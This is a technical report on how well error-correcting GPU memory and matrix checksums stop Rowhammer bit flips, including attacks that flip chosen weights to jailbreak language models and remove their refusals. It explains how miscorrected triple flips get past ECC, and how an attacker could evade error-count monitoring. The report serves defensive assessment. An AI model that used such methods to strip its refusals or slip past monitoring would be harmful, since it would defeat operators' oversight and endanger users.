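With 16 data bytes per codeword, a 7-billion-weight INT8 model fills about 4.4 × 10⁸ codewords. SECDED could repair one flip in each, more than 400 million in total, but it can fail on three flips in the same codeword. The total number of flips, such as the 5 to 25 that Coalson and colleagues needed, therefore does not determine whether SECDED would stop a jailbreak.

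Suppose that 25 flips fall at random. They form 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 pairs, and each pair has a chance of 1 in 4.4 × 10⁸ of sharing a codeword. The chance that any two do so is about

300 / (4.4 × 10⁸) ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁷

or 7 in ten million. In all other cases each flip has a codeword to itself and SECDED corrects all 25. With codewords of 32 data bytes, the chance would double to 14 in ten million. Three flips sharing a 16-byte codeword, the minimum for a miscorrection, would be far rarer still, at about 1 in 80 trillion. About 25,000 random flips would have to accumulate before there was an even chance of two in the same codeword.

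This calculation does not depend on how the flips affect refusals, because the decoder treats all bits alike. If an attacker chose 25 bits to flip purely for their effect and each was in a different codeword, SECDED would correct all of them when the processor next read the weights, and the model would keep refusing.

An attacker needs at least three flips in a codeword to change it without triggering an uncorrectable-error report. Altering 25 codewords would therefore take at least 75 flips, with three or more in each codeword, instead of 25 flips in separate places. This is a considerable practical obstacle because only some cells in a given chip will flip at all, but the code does not guarantee that an attacker cannot overcome it.

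### Why the calculation fails for chosen flips

The figure of 7 in ten million assumes that flips are independent and equally likely to land in any codeword. This assumption describes natural faults. Hamming mostly considered isolated failures, and estimated the risk of double errors from a fixed chance of error per digit. He mentioned jamming as a possible application, but treated it as noise. Lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison also explicitly assume that the probability of multiple errors is negligible.

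Even accidental errors often break this assumption, because neighbouring memory cells share circuits and one faulty part can corrupt several bits at once. Buch cites a large field study of DDR4 server memory in which half of the faults affected more than one bit. According to Kim and colleagues, most DDR5 errors stay within a small region of the chip and affect up to 16 bits per access. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* reports that multi-bit errors also clustered in a GPU's high-bandwidth memory when it was exposed to a neutron beam, and attributes the pattern to the memory's structure.

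Such clusters follow the layout of the chip, so designers can prepare for them. Chipkill, for example, can correct all the errors from one failed chip. An attacker instead looks for the combination of flips that the code handles worst, using only the cells that will flip. Researchers have already produced miscorrected triple flips on a real GPU with error correction on.

The code also has no secret that could make its response unpredictable. The 56% figure is an average over all triples, but the decoder either always miscorrects a particular triple or always reports it. Since the syndrome is He, anyone who knows H can calculate the outcome in advance, without knowing the stored weights. Hiding the code offers little protection, because *Bit-Exact ECC Recovery (BEER)* (2020) presents a way to determine the error-correcting code inside a DRAM chip from the chip's external behaviour.

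### On-die correction and the limits of memory codes

On-die error correction is a separate code inside the DRAM chip that repairs flips before the data leaves the chip. Manufacturers added it because smaller cells produced more single-bit errors, and repairing them internally lets more chips pass as fault-free. It is usually weaker than SECDED. According to *HARP* (2021), LPDDR4 and DDR5 chips use Hamming codes with a minimum distance of 3, which correct one error but do not reliably detect two.

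In the worked example, without the overall check at position 8, flips at positions 3 and 6 would look like a single flip at position 5. The decoder would then change the bit at position 5 too, turning two errors into three.

This can undermine the SECDED code in the memory controller, the circuit that connects the processor to the memory. *COMET* (Alam and Gupta) found that ten possible on-die codes turned, on average, more than 45% of double errors into triple errors. When all three wrong bits reached the controller in the same codeword, a (72,64) SECDED code miscorrected about 55% of them. Up to a quarter of the double errors that SECDED alone would have reported could therefore go unreported. The risk is much lower when each controller codeword combines bits from many chips, because the three errors are then less likely to fall in the same codeword.

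Newer memory reduces the problem. Kim and colleagues report that DDR5 confines on-die miscorrections to a small region, so a strong controller code can handle them more easily. LPDDR6 uses SECDED on the die itself, and HBM4, a type of high-bandwidth memory, can correct an aligned group of 16 bits. But these codes are also fixed and have no secret key, so they have error patterns that an attacker could calculate in advance.

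Memory codes don't detect errors in arithmetic. They also don't detect changes that someone makes to the weights with an ordinary write, because the controller computes new check bits for whatever data it writes.

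## Is error-correcting memory switched on where language models run, and what does it cost?

Data-centre GPUs such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100 normally run with error correction on. Workstation cards such as the A6000 support it, but many systems leave it off, and most consumer cards don't offer it. On an A6000, turning it on takes up about 6% of the memory and slows machine-learning work by 3% to 10%. Coalson and colleagues used an A6000 with error correction off when they jailbroke language models with Rowhammer.

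### Which hardware has it

The difference mostly follows the type of memory. Large data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips placed next to the processor. Workstation and consumer cards use GDDR, a cheaper kind of graphics memory.

| Hardware | Memory | Error correction |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre GPUs (A100, H100) | HBM | SECDED, normally on, plus on-die correction |
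| Workstation cards (A4000, A6000) | GDDR6 | optional, often off |
| Recent consumer cards (RTX 5090) | GDDR7 | on-die correction |
| Older consumer cards (RTX 3080) | GDDR6 | usually none |
| Small computers for robots (Jetson) | LPDDR | available on some models |

*Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that SECDED covers the A100's caches and registers as well as its main memory, so a weight stays protected for most of its way to the arithmetic units. NVIDIA's documentation lists single-bit error correction as a memory feature of its last three data-centre generations, Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell. Some data-centre cards also use GDDR6, including the A40, which has error correction.

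AMD's bulletin on *GPUHammer* says that AMD supports error correction for GDDR6 as well, and that the memory will detect any corruption from Rowhammer and either fix or report it. That is true for one or two flips in a codeword, but a SECDED decoder can miscorrect three.

### Single flips on an A6000

SECDED, which corrects one flipped bit per codeword, can repair the kind of flips that *GPUHammer* produced. The University of Toronto researchers tested four banks (sections) of an A6000's memory with error correction off and found eight cells that flipped, each in a different row. The memory reads a codeword's data from a single row, so no two of these flips shared a codeword.

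Without error correction, a single bit flip could make an image classifier useless. The researchers tried four of the flips on five classifiers with FP16 weights, made 50 attempts with each, and reported the worst result. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit of a weight and cut average accuracy from 71% to 0.1%, while the other two hit mantissa bits and changed it by less than 0.1 percentage points. These figures don't show how much the same flips would harm a quantised model.

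The original GPUHammer paper argued that error correction would stop the attack but left testing this to later work. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing capacity among research institutions, has since reported that, according to the researchers, error correction stopped both GPUHammer and a later attack, GPUBreach.

The Toronto group found no flips on an A100 or on a laptop RTX 3080, but this does not show that those GPUs are immune. Their cells may withstand more accesses, or their built-in countermeasures may have worked against the patterns the group tried. On the A100, on-die correction may also have repaired single flips before anyone could observe them.

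### What it costs

GDDR6 cards keep the check bits in a separate region of their ordinary memory, so error correction takes up space and bandwidth. *GPUHammer* reports a 6.5% loss of memory capacity, close to the ratio of 2 check bytes to 32 data bytes that researchers have inferred for these cards. It also reports that error correction on an A6000 reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12% and slowed machine-learning benchmarks by 3% to 10%. These measurements are for one GDDR6 card and do not cover GPUs with HBM.

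Bandwidth matters more to a language model than to most programs, because the processor reads all the weights for each token. If reading the weights were the only limit on speed, 12% less bandwidth would make each token take 14% longer (1/0.88 = 1.14). A server that answers many users at once reads the weights once for all of them, so bandwidth limits it less.

Losing 6.5% of memory can also reduce a server's capacity by more than 6.5%. An A6000 has 48 GB of memory, and error correction takes about 3 GB of it. An INT4 model with 70 billion weights needs about 36 GB, including a 16-bit scale for every 128 weights. That leaves 12 GB without error correction and 9 GB with it for the intermediate values that the model stores for each conversation, so error correction leaves room for about a quarter fewer conversations of the same length.

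Quantising a model saves much more memory and bandwidth than error correction uses. Converting Llama 3 8B from 16 bits to INT8 frees 8 GB and halves the number of bytes that the processor reads for each token, while error correction takes 3 GB and at most 12% of the bandwidth. This overhead is harder to accept when the operator quantised the model just to make it fit on a smaller card.

### NVIDIA's advice and the clouds' defaults

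NVIDIA responded to GPUHammer by advising customers to turn on error correction. Nussbacher (2025), in *Nvidia warns its GPUs*, quotes a report from The Register that dates the advice to 9 July 2025. NVIDIA added that the risk varies with the memory chip, the platform and the system's settings (The Hacker News, 2025). The advice covered not only the A6000 but also workstation and data-centre products from six generations of chips, as well as Jetson devices, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

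The advice to switch on error correction does not help people whose hardware lacks it. heise online's *GPUBreach* points out that desktop and laptop computers typically have none. Someone who runs a quantised model on a home computer is also outside the usual attack setting, which is a shared machine.

Cloud providers don't always follow the advice either. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found two that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with error correction off by default. The researchers attributed this default to the speed and memory lost when error correction is on, and withheld the providers' names to protect customers. Two providers are too few to show how common the default is, and the researchers did not report whether anyone served language models on those cards. *GPUHammer* reports that Amazon's and Google's clouds let customers turn error correction off on the GPUs they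 rent. A company that serves a model from a rented GPU therefore has to check the setting itself.

GPUBreach also made it riskier to leave error-correcting memory off. Lin and colleagues flipped bits in an A6000's page tables, which record where each program's data is in memory, and this let an ordinary program read and write all of the GPU's memory. They then used this access to change one instruction in a mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of models that relied on it from as much as 80% to 0% without changing any weights. Error-correcting memory accepts ordinary writes as valid, so it can stop such an attack only by correcting the initial bit flips.

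*GPUHammer*'s attack on other customers' models required different customers' data to be in the same memory bank. According to the paper, two NVIDIA features prevent this. Multi-Instance GPU gives each customer a separate part of the memory, and confidential computing mode assigns whole GPUs to one customer.

By August 2026, NVIDIA had changed its guidance. It still recommended error correction, but after an attack called GPUThor bypassed it on workstation cards, OSG relayed the warning that error correction alone is not a complete defence.

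### Memory errors in large GPU fleets

Accidental errors are common enough that large operators have good records of how well error correction handles them. Zhu and colleagues collected error counts from 10,693 GPUs in three American supercomputers.

| System | GPUs | Days | Single-bit errors (corrected) | Double-bit errors (detected, not corrected) | Double-bit share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 849 | 388 | 173,936 | 9 | 0.005% |
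| Perlmutter | 7,604 | 326 | 7,010,888 | 17,926 | 0.26% |
| Polaris | 2,240 | 259 | not recorded | 39,837 | unknown |

*Memory errors that error correction reported in three supercomputers (Zhu and colleagues). Delta's GPUs are a mix of A40s and A100s, and the other two systems have only A100s.*

In logs that recorded both single-bit and double-bit errors, SECDED corrected more than 99.7% of the errors. But a few failing GPUs can produce most of the errors in a log. Only about 5% of the GPUs in Delta and Perlmutter had any single-bit errors. Delta logged 65% of its single-bit errors on one day, and Polaris logged 98% of its double-bit errors on one day.

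Zhu and colleagues also counted events, or times when a GPU's error count had risen since the last reading. A double-bit error ends the program running on the GPU, however many more errors come with it, so the number of events is a better guide to disruption than the number of errors. Delta had 3,324 single-bit events and 2 double-bit events, while Perlmutter had 2,016 and 77. Counting events instead of errors raises Perlmutter's double-bit share from 0.26% to 3.7%. The two systems' event counts are not directly comparable, because Delta read its counters every minute and Perlmutter every hour.

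*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) compared 448 A100s over 895 days with 608 H100s over 146 days. The A100s had 34 errors that NVIDIA's driver classed as uncorrectable, and the H100s had 24. The study partly overlaps with the first one because both cover Delta's A100s. It doesn't report what share of errors was corrected, because the logs left out individual single-bit errors.

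An H100 averaged 88,768 hours between uncorrectable errors, or about ten years, compared with 32 years for an A100. At that rate, a server with eight H100s would have an uncorrectable error about every 15 months. Most of the difference between the two GPUs comes from the H100's larger memory, 96 GB instead of 40 GB. Per gigabyte, the H100's time between errors was only about 25% shorter.

NVIDIA's driver labels an error "uncorrectable" when two bits flip in one codeword, and also when single-bit errors recur at the same location. Of the 34 uncorrectable cases on the A100s, 33 were of the second kind. After either kind, the GPU replaces the affected row with a spare at its next reset. This rule is meant for faulty cells. It might also retire a row in which an attacker keeps flipping the same bit, but neither fleet study tested this.

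NVIDIA's documentation also describes error containment, which limits the harm from an uncorrectable error to the programs that use the affected data. The A100 and H100 have it, but the chip family that includes the A6000 has only row replacement. Cui and colleagues found that row replacement or containment kept the GPU usable in 92% of cases on the H100s, based on only 24 errors. The affected job usually failed anyway. A detected double flip would therefore interrupt a language model service and force it to reload the weights, which would also remove any flips that had built up in them.

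According to *RangeGuard* (2026), uncorrectable memory errors interrupted Meta's training run for the largest Llama 3 model 72 times in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or once every 18 hours. That is one interruption per 295,000 GPU-hours, about a third of the error rate on Delta's H100s. However, Meta counted interruptions of a single job, while Cui and colleagues counted errors.

GPUs are harder than ordinary servers to protect against large memory faults. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* explains that a GPU fetches each block of data from a single memory chip, which makes it impractical to use Chipkill, a technique that corrects the failure of a whole chip. It also reports that multi-bit errors were becoming more common relative to single-bit errors.

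### What the logs leave out

These records are good evidence that SECDED handles most natural errors, but they contain no count of silent data corruption. The logs record only the decoder's result, so a miscorrection appears as a corrected single-bit error. The totals of corrected errors from Delta and Perlmutter could include some miscorrections, and nobody could find them without comparing the data with a known good copy.

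This gap is probably small for natural errors, because single-bit errors far outnumber larger ones. The logs don't show how large it is for deliberate flips, because a fleet could correct seven million accidental errors without any of them matching the patterns an attacker would choose.

The logs might still show an attacker's failed attempts. Each single flip that SECDED repairs adds to the count of corrected errors, so a sudden rise on one GPU is worth investigating. But Polaris did not record these errors, and the logs that Cui and colleagues used did not include them. Where operators do record them, a small attack would be hard to detect from the error count alone. During one burst, Delta logged about 300 single-bit errors a minute for eight hours, while Coalson and colleagues needed at most 25 flips to jailbreak a model.

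## Has SECDED memory held against flips made on purpose?

SECDED memory has stopped some deliberate attacks but not all. Researchers have got wrong values past error correction on DDR3 and DDR4 servers and, in 2026, on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card. On the A6000, the memory reported 94 errors it could not repair and passed on one wrong value as if it had repaired it. None of these attacks targeted a language model, so they do not show that a bit-flip jailbreak can succeed with error correction on.

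### Error correction in ordinary servers

*Exploiting Correcting Codes*, by Cojocar, Razavi and colleagues, recalls that researchers once expected error correction to limit Rowhammer to crashing servers. Two flips in a codeword stop the machine, and it seemed unlikely that an attacker could cause three without first causing two. The same group then did so on servers with DDR3 memory. Finding usable flips could take from 32 minutes to a week, according to the group's own summary, VUSec's *ECCploit* (2018). On one memory module, 0.06% of candidate row combinations would have caused silent data corruption. VUSec concluded that error correction can slow Rowhammer but not stop it, and still advised people to keep using error-correcting memory.

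DDR4 memory added countermeasures that refresh threatened rows early. In *ECC.fail*, Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025) published the first complete attack on DDR4 servers with error correction on. They used an Intel server with default settings and memory from one manufacturer, Hynix. On an idle machine, they produced a wrong value after 2.5 hours on average, and none of the ten runs crashed the server. With another program running, the average rose to about ten hours, and five of ten runs crashed it. They also altered a stored cryptographic key so that the server accepted forged signatures.

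These Intel servers use a code that, unlike plain SECDED, can repair the errors from a whole failed memory chip, but its minimum distance is still only 4, the same as SECDED's. Kamadan and colleagues found that two flips were often enough to make the decoder change the wrong bits. To repair a whole chip's errors, the decoder has to treat many multi-bit patterns as repairable, and two unrelated flips can produce the same syndrome as one of those patterns. Plain SECDED would have reported the two flips as uncorrectable, so a code that repairs more accidental faults can be weaker against an attacker.

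DDR5 chips have on-die error correction, but this has not stopped Rowhammer either. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 devices they tested and took full control of a computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that refreshing the memory three times as often stopped the flips on their test systems. The computer was a desktop, so the experiment provides little evidence about servers, which normally add a second error-correcting code in the memory controller.

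Google employees were among the co-authors of that study. In *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*, Google argues that current error-correcting codes "were not designed as a security measure" and cannot reliably detect errors. This is too sweeping for SECDED, which always corrects one flip in a codeword and always detects two, but it is fair for three or more flips.

### Why GPUs held out until 2026

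Error correction worked well on GPUs at first because researchers could flip so few of their bits. It stopped the attack in *GPUHammer*, which found 16 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, and three later attacks, the most productive of which found 758.

GPUThor, which Lin and colleagues at the University of Toronto published in August 2026, found 114,488 flips per gigabyte on the same model of card and 377,552 on an A5000, compared with 550,000 in an earlier attack on DDR4 memory. The researchers tested four memory banks on each of four workstation cards with error correction off.

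| Card | Flips per GB | Double flips | Triple flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

*GPUThor's results with error correction off. Double and triple flips are totals for four banks, and count cases where two or three bits flipped within the same 16 bytes (Lin and colleagues).*

The number of double flips grows much faster than the number of flips. If n flips fall at random among N blocks of memory, the expected number of blocks with two flips is about

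n² / 2N

A bank on the A6000 holds 128 MB, or about 8.4 million blocks of 16 bytes. The best earlier attack found 95 flips per bank, and at that rate the formula predicts 0.0005 double flips per bank. GPUThor found 14,311 flips per bank, for which the formula predicts 12 double flips, and the actual average was 13. On the A5000, which has smaller banks, the formula predicts 66 and the actual average was 77.

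A 150-fold increase in flips on the A6000 therefore raised the expected number of double flips more than 20,000-fold. The close match with the formula also suggests that most of the double flips were coincidences, and that the researchers did not have to aim at particular codewords to get them. By the same reasoning, the expected number of triple flips in the A5000's four banks was about 0.5, but the researchers found two. That could be chance, or flips may cluster slightly.

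### What happened with error correction on

Lin and colleagues could test error correction only on the A6000, which they owned. They had rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not let customers turn it on. The A5000, the most vulnerable card, therefore remains untested with error correction on, though they estimate that it would have an uncorrectable error every 20 minutes.

The search on the A6000 again covered four banks, which hold about 1% of the card's memory. SECDED corrected the single flips. In 94 cases the memory reported an error it could detect but not correct, and in one case it returned a wrong value without reporting an error. The 94 cases can't be compared directly with the 53 double flips found on this model of card with error correction off, because the two searches used different procedures.

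A detected uncorrectable error occurred about once an hour. The A6000 has no error containment, so each error ended every program on the card and left the card unusable until it was reset. Lin and colleagues cite an average recovery time of 18 minutes in a large computing system. With that recovery time, a continuous attack would put the card out of service for about 5.5 hours a day.

For a company that serves a language model, this outcome is an outage, but the attacker has not changed which requests the model refuses.

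However, before the programs stopped, they could still read the damaged data for up to 10 milliseconds after the memory detected an error. The data also contained more errors than the attack had caused, apparently because the decoder had tried to repair it. Each incident left between 2 and 13 wrong bits, averaging about 5. An A6000 can read at most 768 GB per second, so in 10 milliseconds it could read an 8 GB model about once, which is enough to produce one token. A detected error in the weights could therefore affect about one word of an answer before the service went down.

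Replacing a row after each detected error takes the vulnerable cells out of use, but a bank has only eight spare rows. The A6000 logged a replacement failure after the ninth error, within 18 hours, which made the card eligible for exchange under NVIDIA's policy on defective products. Lin and colleagues bypassed row replacement while collecting the 94 errors, so an operator who left it on might see fewer errors.

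The silent data corruption came from three flips in one codeword. The decoder handled them as a single flip, changed a fourth bit and recorded a successful correction, and no program stopped. If the codeword had held INT8 weights, up to four of them would have been wrong for every user until the next reload, and the operator would have seen only one more corrected error in the error count.

The position of the fourth bit depended only on the positions of the other three. The A6000 result therefore confirms the theory on a card whose error-correcting code the manufacturer has not disclosed.

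One silent error is too few to estimate a rate. The result also does not establish odds of 94 to 1 in the defender's favour, because the researchers were searching without knowing what they would hit. An attacker who prepares can do better, as Kamadan and colleagues showed by completing ten runs on an idle server without a crash.

With error correction on, Lin and colleagues also gained control of the host computer, and no memory code protects against someone who has that control. Preparing for this took about four days on the A6000, whereas the whole attack took 1.1 minutes with error correction off. The delay helps an operator only if they are watching for an attack.

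### What the test revealed about NVIDIA's code

Lin and colleagues inferred part of the card's error-correcting code from the errors. In every detected uncorrectable error, at least two of the flipped bits were within the same 32 bytes, so a codeword covers no more data than that. In some other cases, the memory corrected two flipped bits within the same 32 bytes, which a single SECDED codeword covering all 32 bytes could not have done.

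They concluded that the card divides each 32 bytes into two interleaved halves and protects each half with one check byte. This fits their observations but cannot exactly describe a SECDED code, which would need nine check bits for each 16-byte half, one more than a byte holds.

### Which hardware the results cover

GPUThor produced no flips on the A30, a data-centre card with high-bandwidth memory, or on the RTX 4090, a consumer card with GDDR6X. It also produced none on the newer L4 and L40, or on the A10, although the A10 has GDDR6 memory and belongs to the same generation as the four vulnerable cards. The researchers tested 1 GB of memory on each model. They suggest that these cards either have different countermeasures or are not vulnerable to Rowhammer.

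These results are reassuring for data centres, but they rule out only the attack patterns the researchers tried. The A6000 looked fairly safe in 2025, when *GPUHammer* found two flips per bank on it, but a year later *GPUThor* found more than 14,000.

Data-centre cards such as the A100 and H100 also have error containment, which could keep other customers' programs running after a detected error. Containment does not help with silent errors, which the memory does not detect. Lin and colleagues warn that these cards also rely on SECDED-level codes and that triple flips would still get through, but they did not produce any such flips on an A100 or H100.

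Some news coverage made the findings sound broader than they were. CyberInsider (2026) and The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) both say the 387 double flips and two triple flips occurred with error correction on. The Next Web also reports that the attack took over all four models with it on. In the paper, those 389 cases come from tests with error correction off, and every result with it on comes from the A6000.

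### What this means for a jailbreak

Coalson and colleagues, who jailbroke language models on an A6000 with error correction off, said that attackers can bypass error-correcting codes. Their general claim is correct. When they first published in 2024, the evidence for it came from DDR3 servers, and researchers have since shown bypasses on DDR4 servers and a GPU.

There is no evidence that the paper's own attack would have worked with error correction on. It flipped 19 to 25 bits per model on real hardware, where the cells that could be flipped were few and scattered. SECDED corrects any flip that is the only one in its codeword, and it stopped *GPUHammer*, which found similarly few flips on the same type of card.

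GPUThor makes this less reassuring, but a jailbreak is still harder to achieve than the attacks researchers have carried out with error correction on. A single wrong value in the right place was enough to forge a signature or take over a computer. The jailbreaks in Coalson and colleagues' study took at least five changes, each to a weight they had selected for its effect on refusals. On the A6000, Lin and colleagues found one silent error in half a gigabyte, and the hardware determined its location. They did not test how such an error affects a model's refusals.

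How much SECDED protects therefore depends on how many bits an attacker can flip in a particular memory, and this number could keep rising. *Chronus* (Canpolat, Yağlıkçı and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements in which chips made in 2020 flipped after 4,800 accesses to each neighbouring row, compared with 69,200 for chips made in 2013. As the number of flips per bank rises, double flips in the same word increase with its square and triple flips with its cube.

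### NVIDIA's notice of August 2026

Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division about GPUThor in April 2026. NVIDIA published a security notice on 21 August, according to The Next Web. OSG, which summarised the notice for the institutions in its network, says a driver update alone does not fully solve the problem because the weakness is in the hardware.

Besides error correction, NVIDIA recommends data-centre products for customers who need more assurance. It also recommends reviewing which users share a GPU and checking that the host's IOMMU is active. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that restricts which parts of the host's memory a device such as a GPU can reach.

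NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the host takeover that the researchers demonstrated. Lin and colleagues report that the takeover based on the silent error succeeded even with the IOMMU on, so the IOMMU may not be enough by itself. It also does not protect the weights, which are stored in the GPU's own memory.

### Watching the error counts

NVIDIA also tells customers to monitor corrected and uncorrected errors, unexpected GPU resets and row replacements. An attacker looking for three flips in one codeword will usually find many single flips first, and SECDED counts each one it repairs. Kamadan and colleagues' attack left such records in the operating system's log and the server's hardware management system. They concluded that an administrator watching the logs could have detected the attack, and they recommended more detailed logging and a lower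 threshold for reporting errors.

An attack can leave many corrected errors as evidence. With error correction off, the four banks of the A6000 had about 57,000 flips, nearly all of them the only flip in their codeword, which SECDED can correct. Only about 5% of the GPUs in two of the supercomputers that Zhu and colleagues studied had any corrected errors. Thousands of corrections on one card would therefore stand out, although a failing memory chip can cause the same pattern.

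Lin and colleagues found two weaknesses in this kind of monitoring. First, the count of corrected errors on their card became unreliable after a few thousand and then largely stopped rising, so an operator who checked only for recent increases could mistake a card under heavy attack for one with no new errors. Second, the GPU replaces a row only after it detects an uncorrectable error, so a silent error does not appear in the record of replacements.

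A silent error adds only one correction to the count, so an operator has to notice the search that comes before it. VUSec advised cloud providers to make sure that their error reporting works and that their systems respond safely to errors. An operator who read the logs once a day would have had several chances to notice the four-day search on the A6000, but could easily have missed the 2.5-hour attack on the idle Intel server.

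## How does a checksum find an error in a matrix multiplication?

A checksum finds an error by calculating the same total in two ways. Software adds up the numbers in the result of a matrix multiplication and compares the total with one that it calculates separately from the two original matrices. In whole-number arithmetic, the totals agree if the calculations were correct, so any difference means an error. In floating-point arithmetic, rounding also causes small differences, so the check has to ignore them and misses errors of similar size.

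Huang and Abraham (1984) introduced the method in *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations*, for arrays of many small processors. They wanted to catch a faulty processor without running every calculation two or three times. They relied on Hamming codes to handle errors in memory.

### Two routes to the same total

In a language model, the weight matrix W has one row for each output, and the activation matrix X has one column for each token. To get the number in row i and column j of the product WX, the processor multiplies the numbers in row i of W by the matching numbers in column j of X and adds up the results:

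(WX)ᵢⱼ = Σₖ Wᵢₖ Xₖⱼ

To get the sum of column j, the software adds these numbers over all rows i. The activation Xₖⱼ then occurs once with every weight in column k of W, so those weights can be added first:

Σᵢ (WX)ᵢⱼ = Σₖ (Σᵢ Wᵢₖ) Xₖⱼ

In other words, the column sums of WX equal the column sums of W multiplied by X.

Suppose W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and X has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product WX has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), and its column sums are 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. The column sums of W are 4 and 6, and multiplying them by X gives the same results, 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72.

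The same rule holds for rows. The row sums of X are 11 and 15, and multiplying W by them gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. These are also the row sums of the product.

### Locating and repairing an error

Now suppose a fault changes the 19 to 27.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row sum | Expected row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 27 | 22 | 49 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 | 93 |
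| Column sum | 70 | 72 | | |
| Expected column sum | 62 | 72 | | |

The sums of the first row and first column are both 8 too high, so the error is where they cross. Subtracting 8 from the 27 there restores the correct value, 19. If only a row sum or only a column sum doesn't match its checksum, the fault is probably in the checksum itself, and the result can stay as it is.

Huang and Abraham proved that a matrix with both row and column checksums has a minimum distance of 4, the same as a SECDED codeword. This distance is measured in matrix entries rather than bits, so the check can repair one wrong entry however many of its bits are wrong.

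Several errors can cancel out. If 19, 22, 43 and 50 become 27, 14, 35 and 58, every row and column sum stays the same and the check passes. Huang and Abraham calculated that random errors are very unlikely to do this. Even if one faulty processor calculates the whole result and makes random errors throughout, the checks on a 20 × 20 matrix catch at least 99.99995% of cases. This figure does not apply to errors chosen deliberately.

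### One-sided and two-sided checks

A two-sided check compares row sums and column sums, as in the example. A one-sided check compares only the row sums or only the column sums, which takes less work. If the software checks only the columns, a mismatch identifies the affected token but not which output is wrong, so the software has to recalculate that column. Two errors in the same column can also cancel out, for example if 19 becomes 27 and 43 becomes 35.

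A one-sided check can still locate a single error if it uses a second, weighted sum. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) describes a version that multiplies each number in a row by its position before adding. In the damaged first row, the plain sum is 8 too high. The weighted sum is 1 × 27 + 2 × 22 = 71 instead of 63, which is also 8 too high. Dividing the weighted sum's error by the plain sum's error gives the position of the damaged number, here 8/8 = 1. If the 22 had become 30 instead, the weighted sum would be 16 too high, and the position would be 16/8 = 2.

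The simplest check compares the sum of all the entries in the matrix with the expected total. In the example, the expected total is 4 × 11 + 6 × 15 = 134, but the damaged matrix adds up to 142. This works for small whole numbers but much less well when values are rounded, because the total includes the rounding errors from every row. In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) first tried a single total on matrices with 4,096 rows and caught none of the flipped sign bits. Checking each row separately caught 155 of 200.

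### What the check costs

The check adds little arithmetic to a large multiplication. Multiplying a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix by the activations for one token takes about 16.8 million multiplications. If the software already has the column sums of the weights, a one-sided check adds 4,096 multiplications and about 8,000 additions, which is less than 0.1% more work.

Adding up the weights takes another 16.8 million additions. This is negligible if the software does it once for a 1,000-token prompt, but not if it repeats the sum for every new token. Kosaian and Rashmi (2021) point out in *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* that weights stay the same for every request, so software can calculate their sums once in advance.

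The time a check takes also depends on memory traffic. Kosaian and Rashmi compare a program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves, with the number the GPU can perform in the time it takes to move one byte. For NVIDIA's T4, that number is 203. A language model generating one token at a time for one user performs only about one operation per byte, because each two-byte FP16 weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. The arithmetic units are idle most of the time, so extra arithmetic adds almost no delay, but extra memory traffic slows the model down.

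The usual check adds memory traffic because different parts of the GPU each sum a piece of the result and write their sums to memory, and a separate program reads them back to compare the totals. Kosaian and Rashmi instead had each thread, the smallest unit of work on a GPU, check its own piece using numbers it had already loaded. This takes more arithmetic but no extra reads or writes. They measured both methods for every layer and kept the faster one. The overhead fell from 17% to 4.6% on a small image-recognition network, and from 5.3% to 3.5% on a much larger one. But the thread-level check sums the weights as it reads them, so it cannot detect a flip that was already in memory.

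Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026) tested checksums on language models, which Kosaian and Rashmi had not done. In *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, they report that checksums slowed three Qwen2.5 models, of about 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, by about 6% to 13%. The slowdown was smallest when the server handled 64 requests at once, as expected if memory traffic causes most of it. These figures leave out the time needed to calculate how much rounding error to allow. Gao and colleagues included that time and measured an average overhead of 12% for matrix multiplications on Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor.

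### Why whole numbers are easier to check

When a model uses INT8 for both weights and activations and adds up the products as 32-bit whole numbers, the sums come out the same in any order, so the software can require an exact match. Any single wrong number in the result then changes the sum, and correct arithmetic never causes a false alarm.

The sums can become too large for 32 bits, because 4,096 weights of up to 128 can add up to 524,288 before the software multiplies them by anything. Huang and Abraham let the sums wrap round to the start when they pass the largest value, as a car's mileage counter does. Both calculations wrap in the same way, so they still agree. A single flipped bit in a 32-bit result still shows up, because it changes the sum by less than a full turn of the counter.

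When only a model's weights are quantised, the software usually multiplies them in floating point, so the check has to allow for rounding.

### How rounding hides errors

bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. It can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 therefore gives 256 again, and adding another 1 still gives 256. But adding the two 1s first and then adding 256 gives 258. The two routes of a checksum add numbers in different orders, so they can disagree even when nothing has gone wrong. GPUs reduce the problem by adding in a 32-bit format and rounding only the final result, but some disagreement remains.

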